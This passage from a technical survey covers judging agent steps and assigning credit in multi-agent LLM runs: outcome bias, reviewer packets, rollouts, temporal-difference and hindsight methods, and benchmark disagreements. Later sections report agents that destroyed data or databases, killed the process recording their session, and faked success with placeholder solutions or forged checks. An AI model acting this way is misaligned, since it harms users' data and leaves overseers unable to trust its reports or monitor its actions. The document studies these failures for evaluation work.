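A judge that knows the right answer can work backwards from it, which generally helps it locate causes, but not by much. In Who&When, the correct answer raised step-by-step accuracy on the assembled teams from 15.3% to 25.5%. Zhang and colleagues write that it helped in every case, but all-at-once accuracy on the same teams fell from 13.5% to 12.5%, and step-by-step accuracy on Magentic-One fell from 8.8% to 7.0%, which is about one log. In TraceElephant, the correct answer raised the searching judge's accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%.

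These experiments don't measure outcome bias, because every log came from a failed run and the judge's job was to explain the failure. Detecting it requires varying the result while keeping the decision the same, as Baron and Hershey did. In one of their cases, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that 8% of patients don't survive, and the patient either recovers or dies. People rated the doctor's thinking as better when the operation succeeded, although the risk and the doctor's knowledge were the same. Most participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings still depended on the outcome.

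When a judge knows less than the person who made a decision, a bad result can be fair evidence against that decision, because it may be a sign that the person had a warning the judge never heard about. A judge that sees the agent's complete input has little need for this inference. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related weakness in language models called fallacy oversight, in which the judge ignores a faulty step and looks only at whether the final result is correct. For example, the judge accepts the argument "3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits" because the conclusion is true.

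An engineer can measure outcome bias much as Mohammadi measures detection. The judge rates each step twice, in separate sessions, once with a note that the run passed and once with a note that it failed. If the question is whether the step was reasonable, the flag rates should be the same. If the judge flags the coder's tests 20% of the time after a pass and 60% after a failure, the stated outcome accounts for the 40-point difference.

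Whether to reveal the outcome depends on what the judge is asked. A judge rating whether a step was reasonable shouldn't see the outcome, while a judge looking for the decisive error must be told at least that the run failed. When a developer wants both, the judge should first rate the steps without the outcome. A new session that includes the outcome but not the earlier ratings should then look for the cause. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how a score left over from a previous call can distort a model's later judgment. The study tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect there.

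A judge can also see outcome information by accident. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, includes runs in which researchers planted the error, and some of its records show where. *BLADE* (2026) removes those records before the judge reads the log. Anyone testing a judge on planted errors should do the same, and should also remove such clues from file names and comments.

### A minimum packet for a reviewer

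A reviewer that checks one step while the agent is still working needs at least the following:

1. The user's request in its original words, with any limits on what the agent may do.
2. The acting agent's instructions, and a line on what each later agent will check.
3. Everything in the agent's input when it acted.
4. The proposed action, the agent's reason for it and whether anyone could undo it. The reviewer should get the result only after it has judged the decision.
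5. The full text of the earlier steps that this one relies on, and one line for each of the others.
6. Read-only access to the environment, so that the reviewer can check a claim without changing anything.

The kinds of dependency in *ASCon* (2026) help in choosing the steps for item 5. A step can reuse an earlier step's content, work under a goal or constraint it set, or evaluate or revise it. For the coder's tests, the packet should include the planner's note at step 3 in full, because the tests reuse its content. It should also include the ticket, which sets the goal, but the delivery log can be cut to a line. The packet should leave out the outcome, the scores from earlier reviews and, if the run is finished, the later steps.

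The packet should also instruct the reviewer to answer separate questions about the action, the claims it relies on and any message to the user, because Mohammadi's model missed faults it had the evidence to find. For step 5, the question about claims would be which statement the tests rely on without checking, and what in the environment could confirm it. One database query is enough to check that statement.

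An engineer can test whether the packet is larger than necessary by planting faults in clean runs, as Mohammadi did, and then removing one item from the packet at a time. If paired discrimination stays the same across a good range of faults, the item is probably unnecessary. The planted faults should include at least one false but plausible claim like the planner's, because a reviewer without access to the environment could catch skipped checks and still miss a false claim.

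## Assigning credit to steps from later outcomes

A reviewer that checks a step while the agent is still working can only forecast how the step will affect the result. Once the run ends, the result is known, but it covers the whole run, so someone still has to work out what each step contributed. Marvin Minsky called this the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). His example was a program that plays chess or checkers. It makes a great many decisions in each game, and the final win or loss doesn't show which of them mattered.

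One common way of training agents ignores the problem and gives every step the same credit. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts a task several times, and each run gets the score

$$A(\tau_i) = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is 1 if run $\tau_i$ passed and 0 if it failed, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the results in the group. Training then makes every action in a run more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the billing team makes eight attempts and five pass. Every step of a failed run scores −1.29, so the planner's useful look at the delivery log gets the same penalty as its false note. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, object that a failed run may contain useful decisions and a successful one may contain redundant or mistaken ones.

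### Value and advantage

To give each step its own credit, a researcher can compare the agent's chance of success after the step with its chance before. Xi and colleagues write this with two quantities:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)}[r(u,\tau)], \qquad V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}[Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)]$$

Here $s_t$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $r(u,\tau)$ is the outcome of run $\tau$ on task $u$. With a pass-or-fail outcome, $Q^\pi$ is the chance that agent $\pi$ succeeds if it takes this action and then carries on as usual. The value $V^\pi$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions the agent might take at that point. The advantage is the difference:

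$$A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$$

If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, this is the change in value. The table uses invented values for the billing run.

| Point in the run | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | |
| After step 1: planner reads the ticket | 0.60 | 0 |
| After step 2: planner opens the delivery log | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| After step 3: planner records that times are in UTC | 0.20 | −0.55 |
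| After step 4: coder rewrites the conversion | 0.20 | 0 |
| After step 5: coder writes tests | 0.20 | 0 |
| After step 6: coder runs the tests | 0.20 | 0 |
| After step 7: reviewer submits the repair | 0 | −0.20 |

The changes add up to −0.60. The sum always equals the final result minus the starting chance, because the values in between cancel. A failed run by this team therefore has 0.60 of blame in total to divide among its steps, and a successful one has 0.40 of credit. Step 2 earns credit even though the run failed, and step 3 takes more blame to balance it. Steps 4 to 6 get 0, whereas Fan and colleagues' labels would give each of them an inherited −1.

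Step 2 gets a credit of 0.15 only because this planner sometimes skips the delivery log. Suppose it opens the log in 40% of runs, and the team succeeds 75% of the time when it does and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The value before the step is the average, 60%. If the planner always opened the log, the value would already be 0.75 before step 2 and the step would get no credit, like the diagnostic that an agent always runs. The credit for step 3 also depends on how often the planner makes that choice. If it writes the false note in a quarter of the runs that reach that point, the team must succeed about 93% of the time in the rest for the value before the step to be 0.75.

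The reviewer loses 0.20 at step 7 although the damage happened at step 3. The value of 0.20 after step 6 means that the team still catches the mistake in one continuation out of five, presumably because the reviewer opens a stored record. Catching it would have earned the reviewer 0.80, while submitting the repair removes the last chance to catch it. Weighted by probability, the two changes average to zero (0.2 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.20), as advantages always do. A developer who reads the column of changes therefore sees both the planner's error and the missed check, while the decisive-error rule would flag only step 3.

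In a real run, nobody knows the values in the middle column, so researchers use four kinds of method to estimate them or do without them.

### Continuing the run many times

The most direct estimate comes from rollouts. An engineer restores the run to a chosen point, lets the agent continue $n$ times, and takes the share of continuations that pass. If the true chance is $p$, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

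$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 8 rollouts and $p = 0.5$, it is about 0.18, more than the whole credit that step 2 earned. An engineer who ran 8 rollouts before step 2 and 8 after it would find no improvement, or an apparent decline, about 35% of the time. To tell 0.60 from 0.75 reliably takes

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 150$$

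rollouts at each point, where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The billing run has seven points with an unknown value, so this comes to about 1,050 continuations of a seven-step run.

Big drops take far fewer rollouts to detect. By the same formula, about nine at each point are enough to tell 0.75 from 0.20. For debugging, it makes sense to start with ten or so at every point, find the largest drop, and run more only around it. The developer would probably find the planner's note this way with about 70 rollouts, but would learn little about whether the delivery log helped.

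Many researchers who label training data with rollouts use a yes-or-no label instead of the share that pass. Xi and colleagues describe a common rule that gives an action the label 1 if any rollout after it succeeds and 0 otherwise. With $n$ rollouts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of getting the label 1 is $1 - (1-p)^n$. After the planner's false note, where $p = 0.2$, 8 rollouts give the label 1 about 83% of the time, and 16 give it 97% of the time. Extra rollouts normally improve an estimate, but under this rule they make a harmful step more likely to count as good. The rule tests whether the agent can still recover, and after the note this team usually can, even though most of its rollouts fail. Steps 2 and 3 would almost always get the same label.

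### Learning from neighbouring estimates

Rollouts are expensive because each one shows the value of only one point. Temporal-difference methods train a scorer on complete runs and correct its estimate at each step with its own estimates at later steps. Xi and colleagues did this for AgentPRM in November 2025. Writing $M_t$ for the scorer's estimate after step $t$, they compute

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \hat{Q}_t = \hat{A}_t + M_{t-1}$$

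The reward $r_t$ is 0 until the last step, whose label is simply the outcome. The discount $\gamma$ makes distant success count for less, and $\lambda$, which Xi and colleagues set to 0.95, controls how far later surprises reach back. With $\gamma = 1$, the formulas for an earlier step rearrange to

$$\hat{Q}_t = M_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

so the label for a step is the scorer's current estimate plus the later changes in that estimate, each one weighted less than the one before.

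Suppose an untrained scorer gives 0.5 at every point of the billing run. Its estimate changes only at step 7, where the failure lowers it by 0.5. Step 3 then gets the label 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.09, and step 2 gets 0.11. A single failed run therefore hardly separates the planner's good step (step 2) from its bad one (step 3). Other attempts at the same task, of which Xi and colleagues collected 16, separate them. In attempts where the planner opened the log and didn't write the note, step 2 mostly gets a label near 1. The scorer receives the same history before step 3 in all these attempts, so training moves its score for step 2 close to the average of their labels.

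Xi and colleagues train the scorer to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2 + \beta\,\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

averaged over the training steps, with $\beta = 1$. The first term covers what they call promise, the chance of eventual success. The second covers progress, the change from one step to the next. If the scorer is 0.1 too optimistic about every step of a run, the second term is zero, but if it fails to notice the drop at step 3, the second term penalises it. Performance fell when they removed the second term.

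They tested the scorer on three simulated environments: a web shop, a grid world with doors and keys (BabyAI), and a crafting game based on Minecraft recipes (TextCraft). At each turn, the agent proposed several next actions for each of several partial runs, and the scorer decided which to keep. The table shows their widest search, with 8 partial runs and 8 proposals for each. An outcome-only scorer learns from whole runs, and a value-only scorer gives every step the outcome of its run. The figures are success rates in percent, except on BabyAI, where they are average rewards out of 100.

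| Agent model and task | Outcome-only | Value-only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, web shop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| 3 billion, BabyAI | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| 3 billion, TextCraft | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 billion, web shop | 8.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 billion, BabyAI | 78.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| 0.5 billion, TextCraft | 27.8 | 26.8 | 32.9 |

The gains are large for the bigger model on the web shop and TextCraft. On BabyAI's 90 test tasks, AgentPRM beat the value-only scorer by only 0.7 points with the bigger model. With the smaller model and a narrower search, it scored lower than the value-only scorer, 82.9 to 84.6. On TextCraft, the smaller model scored 32.9 with search, which only matches its score without search after fine-tuning on its own successful runs.

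Xi and colleagues also compared temporal-difference labels with rollout labels. The rollouts used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and produced a worse scorer on all three tasks they tried, with 70.5 against 76.0 on the web shop, for example. But those rollout labels followed the any-success rule with 16 rollouts, which marks a point with a 0.2 chance of success as good 97% of the time. Labels based on the share of successes might have done better, but Xi and colleagues don't report a test of them. Their evidence that the scorer assigns credit correctly is also fairly weak. The scorer gives higher scores to actions in successful runs than in failed ones, but it could do that by distinguishing good runs from bad ones without identifying which steps made them good.

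### Looking back from success

Hindsight methods start from successful runs and check which actions turn up in them unusually often. Suppose that in a certain situation an agent takes some action 30% of the time, but 60% of its successes from that situation include it. The action then doubles the chance of success. This follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

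where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $h$ is how often it took that action among the runs that succeeded. In the billing example, the planner opens the delivery log in 40% of runs and in 50% of successes, so the ratio is 1.25, and 0.60 × 1.25 gives the value of 0.75 after step 2. Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced this approach in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019). Their general version also covers tasks that give rewards along the way.

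The equation holds if the same agent produces all the runs, the runs start from the same situation, and the agent sometimes takes the action. Situations count as the same only if they match in every respect that affects both the action and the result. Suppose a researcher treats two runs as starting from the same situation because the agent sees the same screen in both, but in one run it has already read a helpful manual. If reading the manual makes the agent more likely both to take the action and to succeed, the action gets credit for some of the manual's effect.

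A language model can phrase the same action in countless ways, so we can't estimate $h$ by counting how often it takes each one. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates $h$ with the agent's own model. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took, averaged over the action's tokens so that length doesn't matter. This takes about 8.3% of the training time, because the model scores existing text without generating more.

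However, Tan and colleagues divide this score by the average score of all the actions in the run, rather than by the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome. For example, a run might contain a routine action whose probability is 0.95 with or without knowledge of the outcome, and an unusual action whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60 once the outcome is known. The true ratios are 1 and 2. HCAPO divides 0.95 and 0.60 by their average and gets about 1.23 and 0.77, so the routine action gets more credit than the one that helped. Tan and colleagues justify the shortcut by noting that an action's original probability equals its average probability over all possible outcomes, but they average over the steps of one run, which gives a different quantity.

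*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the missing division. The model scores each action twice, once with the original prompt and once with the final observation added, and the ratio of the two scores determines the action's weight. In the imagined run, the weights are 0.67 for the routine action and 1.33 for the unusual one, after scaling them to average 1. In the paper's tests on the web shop, weighting results by this ratio gave a success rate of 79.4%, compared with 75.8% for weighting them by the hindsight score alone and 73.8% for comparing the results of runs that pass through the same situation.

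Chakrabarti and Indurthi call the weights "relevance" and say they don't measure causal contribution. In the billing run, the hindsight prompt would add little more than the fact that the hidden test passed. It would include nothing about time zones, so the model would probably rate the UTC note roughly as plausible as before. The approach should work better when the final observation shows what the agent had to do, as in a household game that ends with a clean mug in a cupboard. In a failed run with a reward of 0, every step gets 0 whatever its ratio, because the weights multiply the reward. Only comparisons with other runs in the same situation can then separate step 2 from step 3.

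Hindsight scoring also gives little information about mistakes in successful runs. HCAPO and RELACE both drop negative step-level corrections in these runs to avoid punishing good behaviour because of noise, so they can't penalise a mistake that the agent later repaired.

### Counting instead of asking

In GraphHCA, Zhu and colleagues avoid the hindsight prompt. If the environment always responds in the same way and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then the ratio equals the success chance after the step divided by the chance before it. They estimate those chances from the runs themselves. The agent attempts a task 8 times, and a program merges identical states from all the attempts into one graph. It then works backwards from the end with

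$$\hat{\Phi}(s) = \bar{\gamma}\,\sum_a \hat{q}(a \mid s)\,\hat{\Phi}(s'_a)$$

where $\hat{q}(a \mid s)$ is how often the attempts took action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'_a$ is the state it led to. Goal states have the value 1 and failure states 0. The factor $\bar{\gamma} = 0.95$ makes longer routes worth less, since merging the states erases how long each run took to get there. The credit for a step is

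$$\hat{\ell}(s,a) = \log\hat{\Phi}(s'_a) - \log\hat{\Phi}(s)$$

with a floor of 0.01 under each value, because the logarithm of 0 is infinite.

The logarithm shifts blame from the planner's note to the reviewer's submission. With the billing values and no discount, step 2 earns +0.22, step 3 (the note) gets −1.32 and step 7 (the submission) gets −3.00, so the submission looks more than twice as bad as the note. Zhu and colleagues avoid comparing such numbers directly by scaling each step's credit against the other actions taken from the same state, with the same formula that GRPO applies to whole runs. But if only two different credits occur at a state, scaling removes the size of the difference between them. If 2 of 8 attempts write the false note and the other 6 all do equally well, the two notes each get −1.73 whether the note lowered the chance of success by 55 points or by 1.

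Zhu and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the any-success rule. They replaced the average in the recursion with the best continuation seen from each state, so a state counts as good if any attempt reached the goal quickly from there. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, this lowered the success rate from 95.7% to 90.1%, averaged over three training runs. Intermediate versions scored between the two. This supports estimating how often the agent succeeds from a state, rather than recording only whether it can.

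The three hindsight papers report results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the same two environments. The table shows success rates in percent. GiGPO, an established method, compares actions taken in the same observed situation by how their runs turned out.

| Paper | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: GiGPO | ALFWorld: new method | Web shop: GRPO | Web shop: GiGPO | Web shop: new method |
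|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues (HCAPO) | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues (GraphHCA) | 71.1 | 89.5 | 95.7 | 64.1 | 74.2 | 81.3 |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi (RELACE) | 77.9 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 79.4 |

Giving each step its own credit beats giving the whole run one score in every pair of columns, which is the firmest result here. The comparisons among step-level methods are less certain. The figure for plain GRPO on the web shop varies by 14.6 points between papers, while none of the new methods beats GiGPO by more than 7.1. Chakrabarti and Indurthi, like Tan and colleagues, took their baseline figures from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods. On the web shop, GraphHCA only tied with GraphGPO, an older method that scores steps by their distance from the goal.

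Merging states requires different attempts to pass through identical states. This happens often in a game with a few rooms and rarely in a conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use this objection to argue for learning step rewards from comparisons of whole runs. They train a second copy of the agent's model to find better runs more probable than worse ones. The reward for a step is then

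$$r_\phi(o_{1:t}, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

where $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far, $\pi_\phi$ is the second copy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before the update. A step earns credit if the copy finds it more probable than the agent did. The method also works when only a judge's rating is available at the end, as in the role-played negotiations and conversations they tested. But the training compares only the totals of whole runs. If every billing run that contained the false note also contained the coder's faulty conversion, no comparison between runs would show how to divide the blame between the two.

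### Correcting one step and running the agent again

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected mistake by replacing it to see whether the run then succeeds. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to automatically label the decisive error in failed runs. An analyser model receives the failed run, any error messages and the reference solution. Starting at the first step, it proposes a minimal correction that shouldn't give away the whole solution, and the agents continue from there. If the new run fails, the analyser moves to the next step. The first step whose correction leads to success gets the label. The paper's formula swaps success and failure, but its algorithm has them right.

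A single rerun for each step can't separate a good correction from good luck. Suppose the analyser finds nothing wrong with step 1 of the billing run, reading the ticket, and leaves it unchanged. The rerun still has a 60% chance of passing, and if it passes, the search labels that step the decisive error. If it fails, the rerun from step 2 passes 75% of the time. The search reaches step 3, where the mistake is, in only 10% of cases (0.4 × 0.25). The problem is smaller for tasks that the agents almost never solve, or if the analyser skips steps that need no correction.

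An engineer can fix this by also repeating the run with the original step left in place. After the original note, the billing team succeeds 20% of the time. With a corrected note, it might succeed about 90% of the time, and ten reruns of each would usually show the difference. At step 1, the original and corrected versions would both succeed 60% of the time, so the engineer would see that the correction made no difference. This comparison takes about as many reruns as estimating a big drop from rollouts, but it also tests a particular repair.

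The analyser's knowledge of the solution can also affect the labels. For example, its correction of step 1 might have the planner note that someone should check how the program stores its times. The run would then pass, and step 1 would be blamed for lacking a hint that nobody on the team could have had.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues produce further examples by corrupting a random step in a successful run. If the rerun fails, they label the corrupted step as the decisive error. This has the same weakness, because the billing team would fail 40% of the time even after a harmless change to step 1. The two procedures together gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent frameworks, which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find decisive errors. They report that it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18% on Who&When, whose labels come from people. The automatic labels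 must therefore contain some information, however many are due to chance.

### Mixing the credit of the run and the step

Credit for a whole run is crude but rests directly on the outcome. Credit for a single step is more specific, but it comes from a handful of comparisons and is therefore noisy. Many training methods add the two in fixed proportions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method called GACA, which varies the proportions from step to step:

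$$A_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,A_t^{\text{run}} + \lambda_t\,A_t^{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}$$

Here $c_t$ is how surprising the agent's response was under its own probabilities, relative to the average response in that run. A response of average surprise gets a weight of 0.75 on step-level credit, and one at least twice as surprising gets only step-level credit. The idea is that surprise often means the agent had several different options, so its choice matters more.

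The researchers compared several mixtures on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Credit used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Run only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Half run, half step | 93.05% |
| A quarter run, three quarters step | 92.41% |
| GACA | 96.88% |
| GACA with the surprise scores shuffled within each run | 88.54% |

Either kind of credit alone does clearly worse than an even mixture, and the shuffled version suggests that it matters which steps get the extra step-level credit. But GACA's lead over the even mixture is about five of the 128 test tasks, and each setting has only one training run, for which the researchers tested a checkpoint every five updates and picked the best. Surprise is also an imperfect sign of importance, because GACA averages it over all the words in a response. The planner's note might be a fluent paragraph in which only the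 word "UTC" could plausibly have been different. Its average surprise would then be low, so it would get more of the run's general blame and less of its own.

Another approach is to train a separate scorer for one kind of step. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. The agent searches for Charles's father, finds the name, and then gives the father as its answer. Outcome-only training penalizes the good search as much as the bad answer, even though the search raised the chance of success and the answer reduced it to zero.

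Ma and colleagues have DeepSeek-R1 read whole runs and mark each tool call 1 if it contributed substantively to the task and the agent used the tool correctly, and 0 otherwise. They train a smaller model on 10,000 runs marked this way and use its scores as rewards for the calls, while the final answer keeps its own reward. The marks are DeepSeek-R1's judgments made in hindsight, so a sensible search that found nothing may well get a 0.

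Simply combining these rewards with GRPO taught the agent to make fewer tool calls, because a call it doesn't make can't score badly. To prevent this, each call is compared only with calls made at the same turn in other attempts, and the tool rewards get a small weight, 0.05 in one training method and 0.01 in GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven sets of questions rose from 32.75% to 34.93% in the first method and from 42.33% to 43.49% in GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model gained about 2 points in both, so all four averages improved modestly.

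### What the estimates depend on

Value depends on the particular agent, so all of these estimates do too. In a billing team whose coder checks real records first, the planner might lose only 0.05 for the false note instead of 0.55, and a scorer trained on the original team's runs would penalize that planner far too heavily. The agent also changes during training, so estimates from an earlier version may no longer fit. GraphHCA and RELACE largely avoid this by using fresh runs at every update. A developer who uses a scorer trained once should retrain it, or at least recheck it, after changing the model or instructions of any agent on the team.

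The methods also differ in what they need to repeat. Rollouts and replay need an environment that a team can restore to the middle of a run. Temporal-difference and hindsight methods can work from complete runs, but they need several attempts at the same task, usually 8 or 16. The main experiments all used simulated shops, games, searches and conversations, which are easy to restart. A team could copy the billing program and its database into a test environment and run it a thousand times, but it couldn't do the same with an agent that negotiates with real suppliers, who would remember the first attempt.

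If the environment doesn't always respond in the same way, the change in value also includes luck. An agent that emails a customer with a question may get a helpful answer within a minute or no answer at all. The value rises if the customer answers and falls if they don't. The advantage of the email is the average change in value over the possible outcomes, but a developer with only one run sees only one of them.

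The noise is worse in long runs because situations rarely repeat. Methods that compare actions from the same state have nothing to compare when a state occurs in only one attempt. In that case, GraphHCA and RELACE give the step no credit of its own, so it gets only the run's score. If an agent's eight attempts all diverge from one another after the first few steps, most of the later steps get only the run's score, and training is close to plain GRPO for the part of the run where a mistake would be hardest to find by hand.

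All of them also measure success with the outcome check, so they credit any step that helps the run pass. The agent that freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment probably raised its chance of passing, so even a perfect estimate of the advantage would reward the deletion.

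## Measuring how often step verdicts and outcomes disagree

When a judge marks a step as wrong and the run passes anyway, either the agent succeeded despite a wrong step or the judge made a mistake. To find out which, an engineer needs human labels for the steps. If the verdicts disagree with the labels, the judge is usually at fault, although human labels contain mistakes too. The labels would sometimes disagree with the outcome even if the judge were perfect.

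### Wrong steps in successful runs, right steps in failed ones

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, includes step labels and outcomes for all 1,000 runs. The first two columns of figures in the table come from their paper. The last two are those percentages multiplied by the average run length.

| Task source | Wrong steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs | Wrong steps per successful run | Correct steps per failed run |
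|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 25.5% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 64.3% | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 47.3% | 1.0 | 7.5 |

Successful runs contain about half a wrong step on average, except on τ²-Bench, where they contain about one. HotpotQA has the highest percentage of wrong steps in successful runs, largely because those runs average only 2.7 steps.

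Failed runs vary much more. On HotpotQA and GAIA, the first error often comes at step 1, typically because the agent calls a tool incorrectly or has no workable search plan. On τ²-Bench it tends to come later, when the agent breaks a company policy or misreads a new request from the customer. The timing strongly affects the percentages because later steps can inherit a −1 label, so if the agent makes an error at step 1 and never corrects it, the whole run can end up labelled −1.

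Under the rule, only steps 1 and 2 of the billing run are correct, or 29% of the run. If each step were judged on its own, only the planner's note and perhaps the reviewer's submission would be wrong, so 71% to 86% of the steps would be correct. The rule therefore brings the labels closer to the outcome in failed runs. In successful runs it moves them further from it, because an error that the agent takes three more steps to correct can count as four wrong steps instead of one.

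Rahman and colleagues compared labels with outcomes for whole runs. The table groups the 2,518 runs behind TRAVERSE by whether the agent solved the task and whether annotators marked a first mistake. The paper reports the counts 343 and 588, and the other two are approximate, calculated from its percentages.

| | Annotators marked a first mistake | Annotators marked no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the task | 343 | about 810 |
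| Agent failed the task | about 780 | 588 |

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake and failed in about 42% of the runs without one. A judge that agreed with the annotators on every run and predicted failure exactly when there was a mistake would get the outcome wrong in 931 runs, or 37%. Cohen's kappa between "has a mistake" and "failed" is only about 0.27, compared with 0.77 between two annotators deciding whether a run has a mistake. Grading step judges by how well they predict outcomes would therefore give a perfect judge a poor score.

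### Why labels and outcomes disagree

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it contains a mistake and still solves the task. The 30.5% therefore includes runs where the agent noticed and fixed its mistake, runs where a failing test prompted a correction, and runs where the mistake did not matter. Their rates for each field imply that about 185 of the 343 recoveries were software runs, although software runs make up less than a quarter of all runs.

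Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of failed runs, and they describe these failures as building up gradually across several weak decisions. For example, an agent's chance of success might start at 60% and fall by 5 points at each of twelve steps, reaching zero without any single step looking bad enough to count as a mistake. Some of these runs may instead contain a mistake that the annotators overlooked.

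Step verdicts and outcomes can also disagree by chance. Under the values assumed earlier, the billing team still succeeds in one out of five continuations after the planner's false note, so some runs pass despite a wrong step, even though the label and the check are both right. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary when an agent repeats a task. Their benchmark has 320 office, shopping, travel and similar tasks with simulated services such as email and calendars, and each agent attempts each task three times from the same starting state. On the 229 tasks without images or video, Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least once on 76.4% and all three times on 46.7%, so it both passed and failed on roughly 30% of them. A pass also requires a good enough score for the steps, so not all of this variation is in the outcomes.

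Outcome checks can miss harm that a step judge ought to catch. The 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their safety audit include 19 that overwrote files, 17 that deleted data and 13 that destroyed a database. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. In one run the agent killed the process recording its session, and the run still passed. Depending on which model did the audit, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, at most 1.2% of all solved runs.

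The audit may have missed some cases. Rahman and colleagues write that the candidates came from a keyword scan and were then assessed by a model, but also that a scan for fixed text patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. It isn't clear how both can be true unless the two scans were very different. While reading the runs, they found agents that faked success, for example by submitting a placeholder solution or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks where no automatic check could expose the fake.

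Sometimes the outcome check itself is wrong. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, collected the patches that 35 public configurations of a simple coding agent had produced for the same 250 problems. The configurations mostly used different models, and the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. Three language models judged each patch from the issue and the patch alone, without seeing the agent's steps or the test results. Li then had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the patches, giving it the maintainers' fix and the tests but not the test results or the other judges' verdicts.

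| Test result | Verdict of the three judges | GPT-5.5 disputed the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Most accepted the patch | 41 of 175 (23%) |
| Passed | Most rejected the patch | 86 of 175 (49%) |
| Failed | All rejected the patch | 2 of 69 (3%) |
| Passed | All accepted the patch | 2 of 70 (3%) |

In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, GPT-5.5 judged that the tests might be stricter than the issue required. Tests can also be too lenient, as the billing program's hidden test would have been without a late-evening sale. The table doesn't show how common faulty tests are overall, because Li chose patches on which judges and tests disagreed. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and human engineers have yet to review the patches. When Li adjusted for the disputed results, the average share of failed patches that each judge accepted fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so faulty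 tests seem to explain a small part of the disagreement.

### How often judges mislabel steps

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges on AgentProcessBench, using two measures. Step accuracy is the share of steps where the judge's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs where the judge and the annotators give their first −1 to the same step, or where neither gives a −1. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, reached 81.6% step accuracy and 65.8% first-error accuracy.

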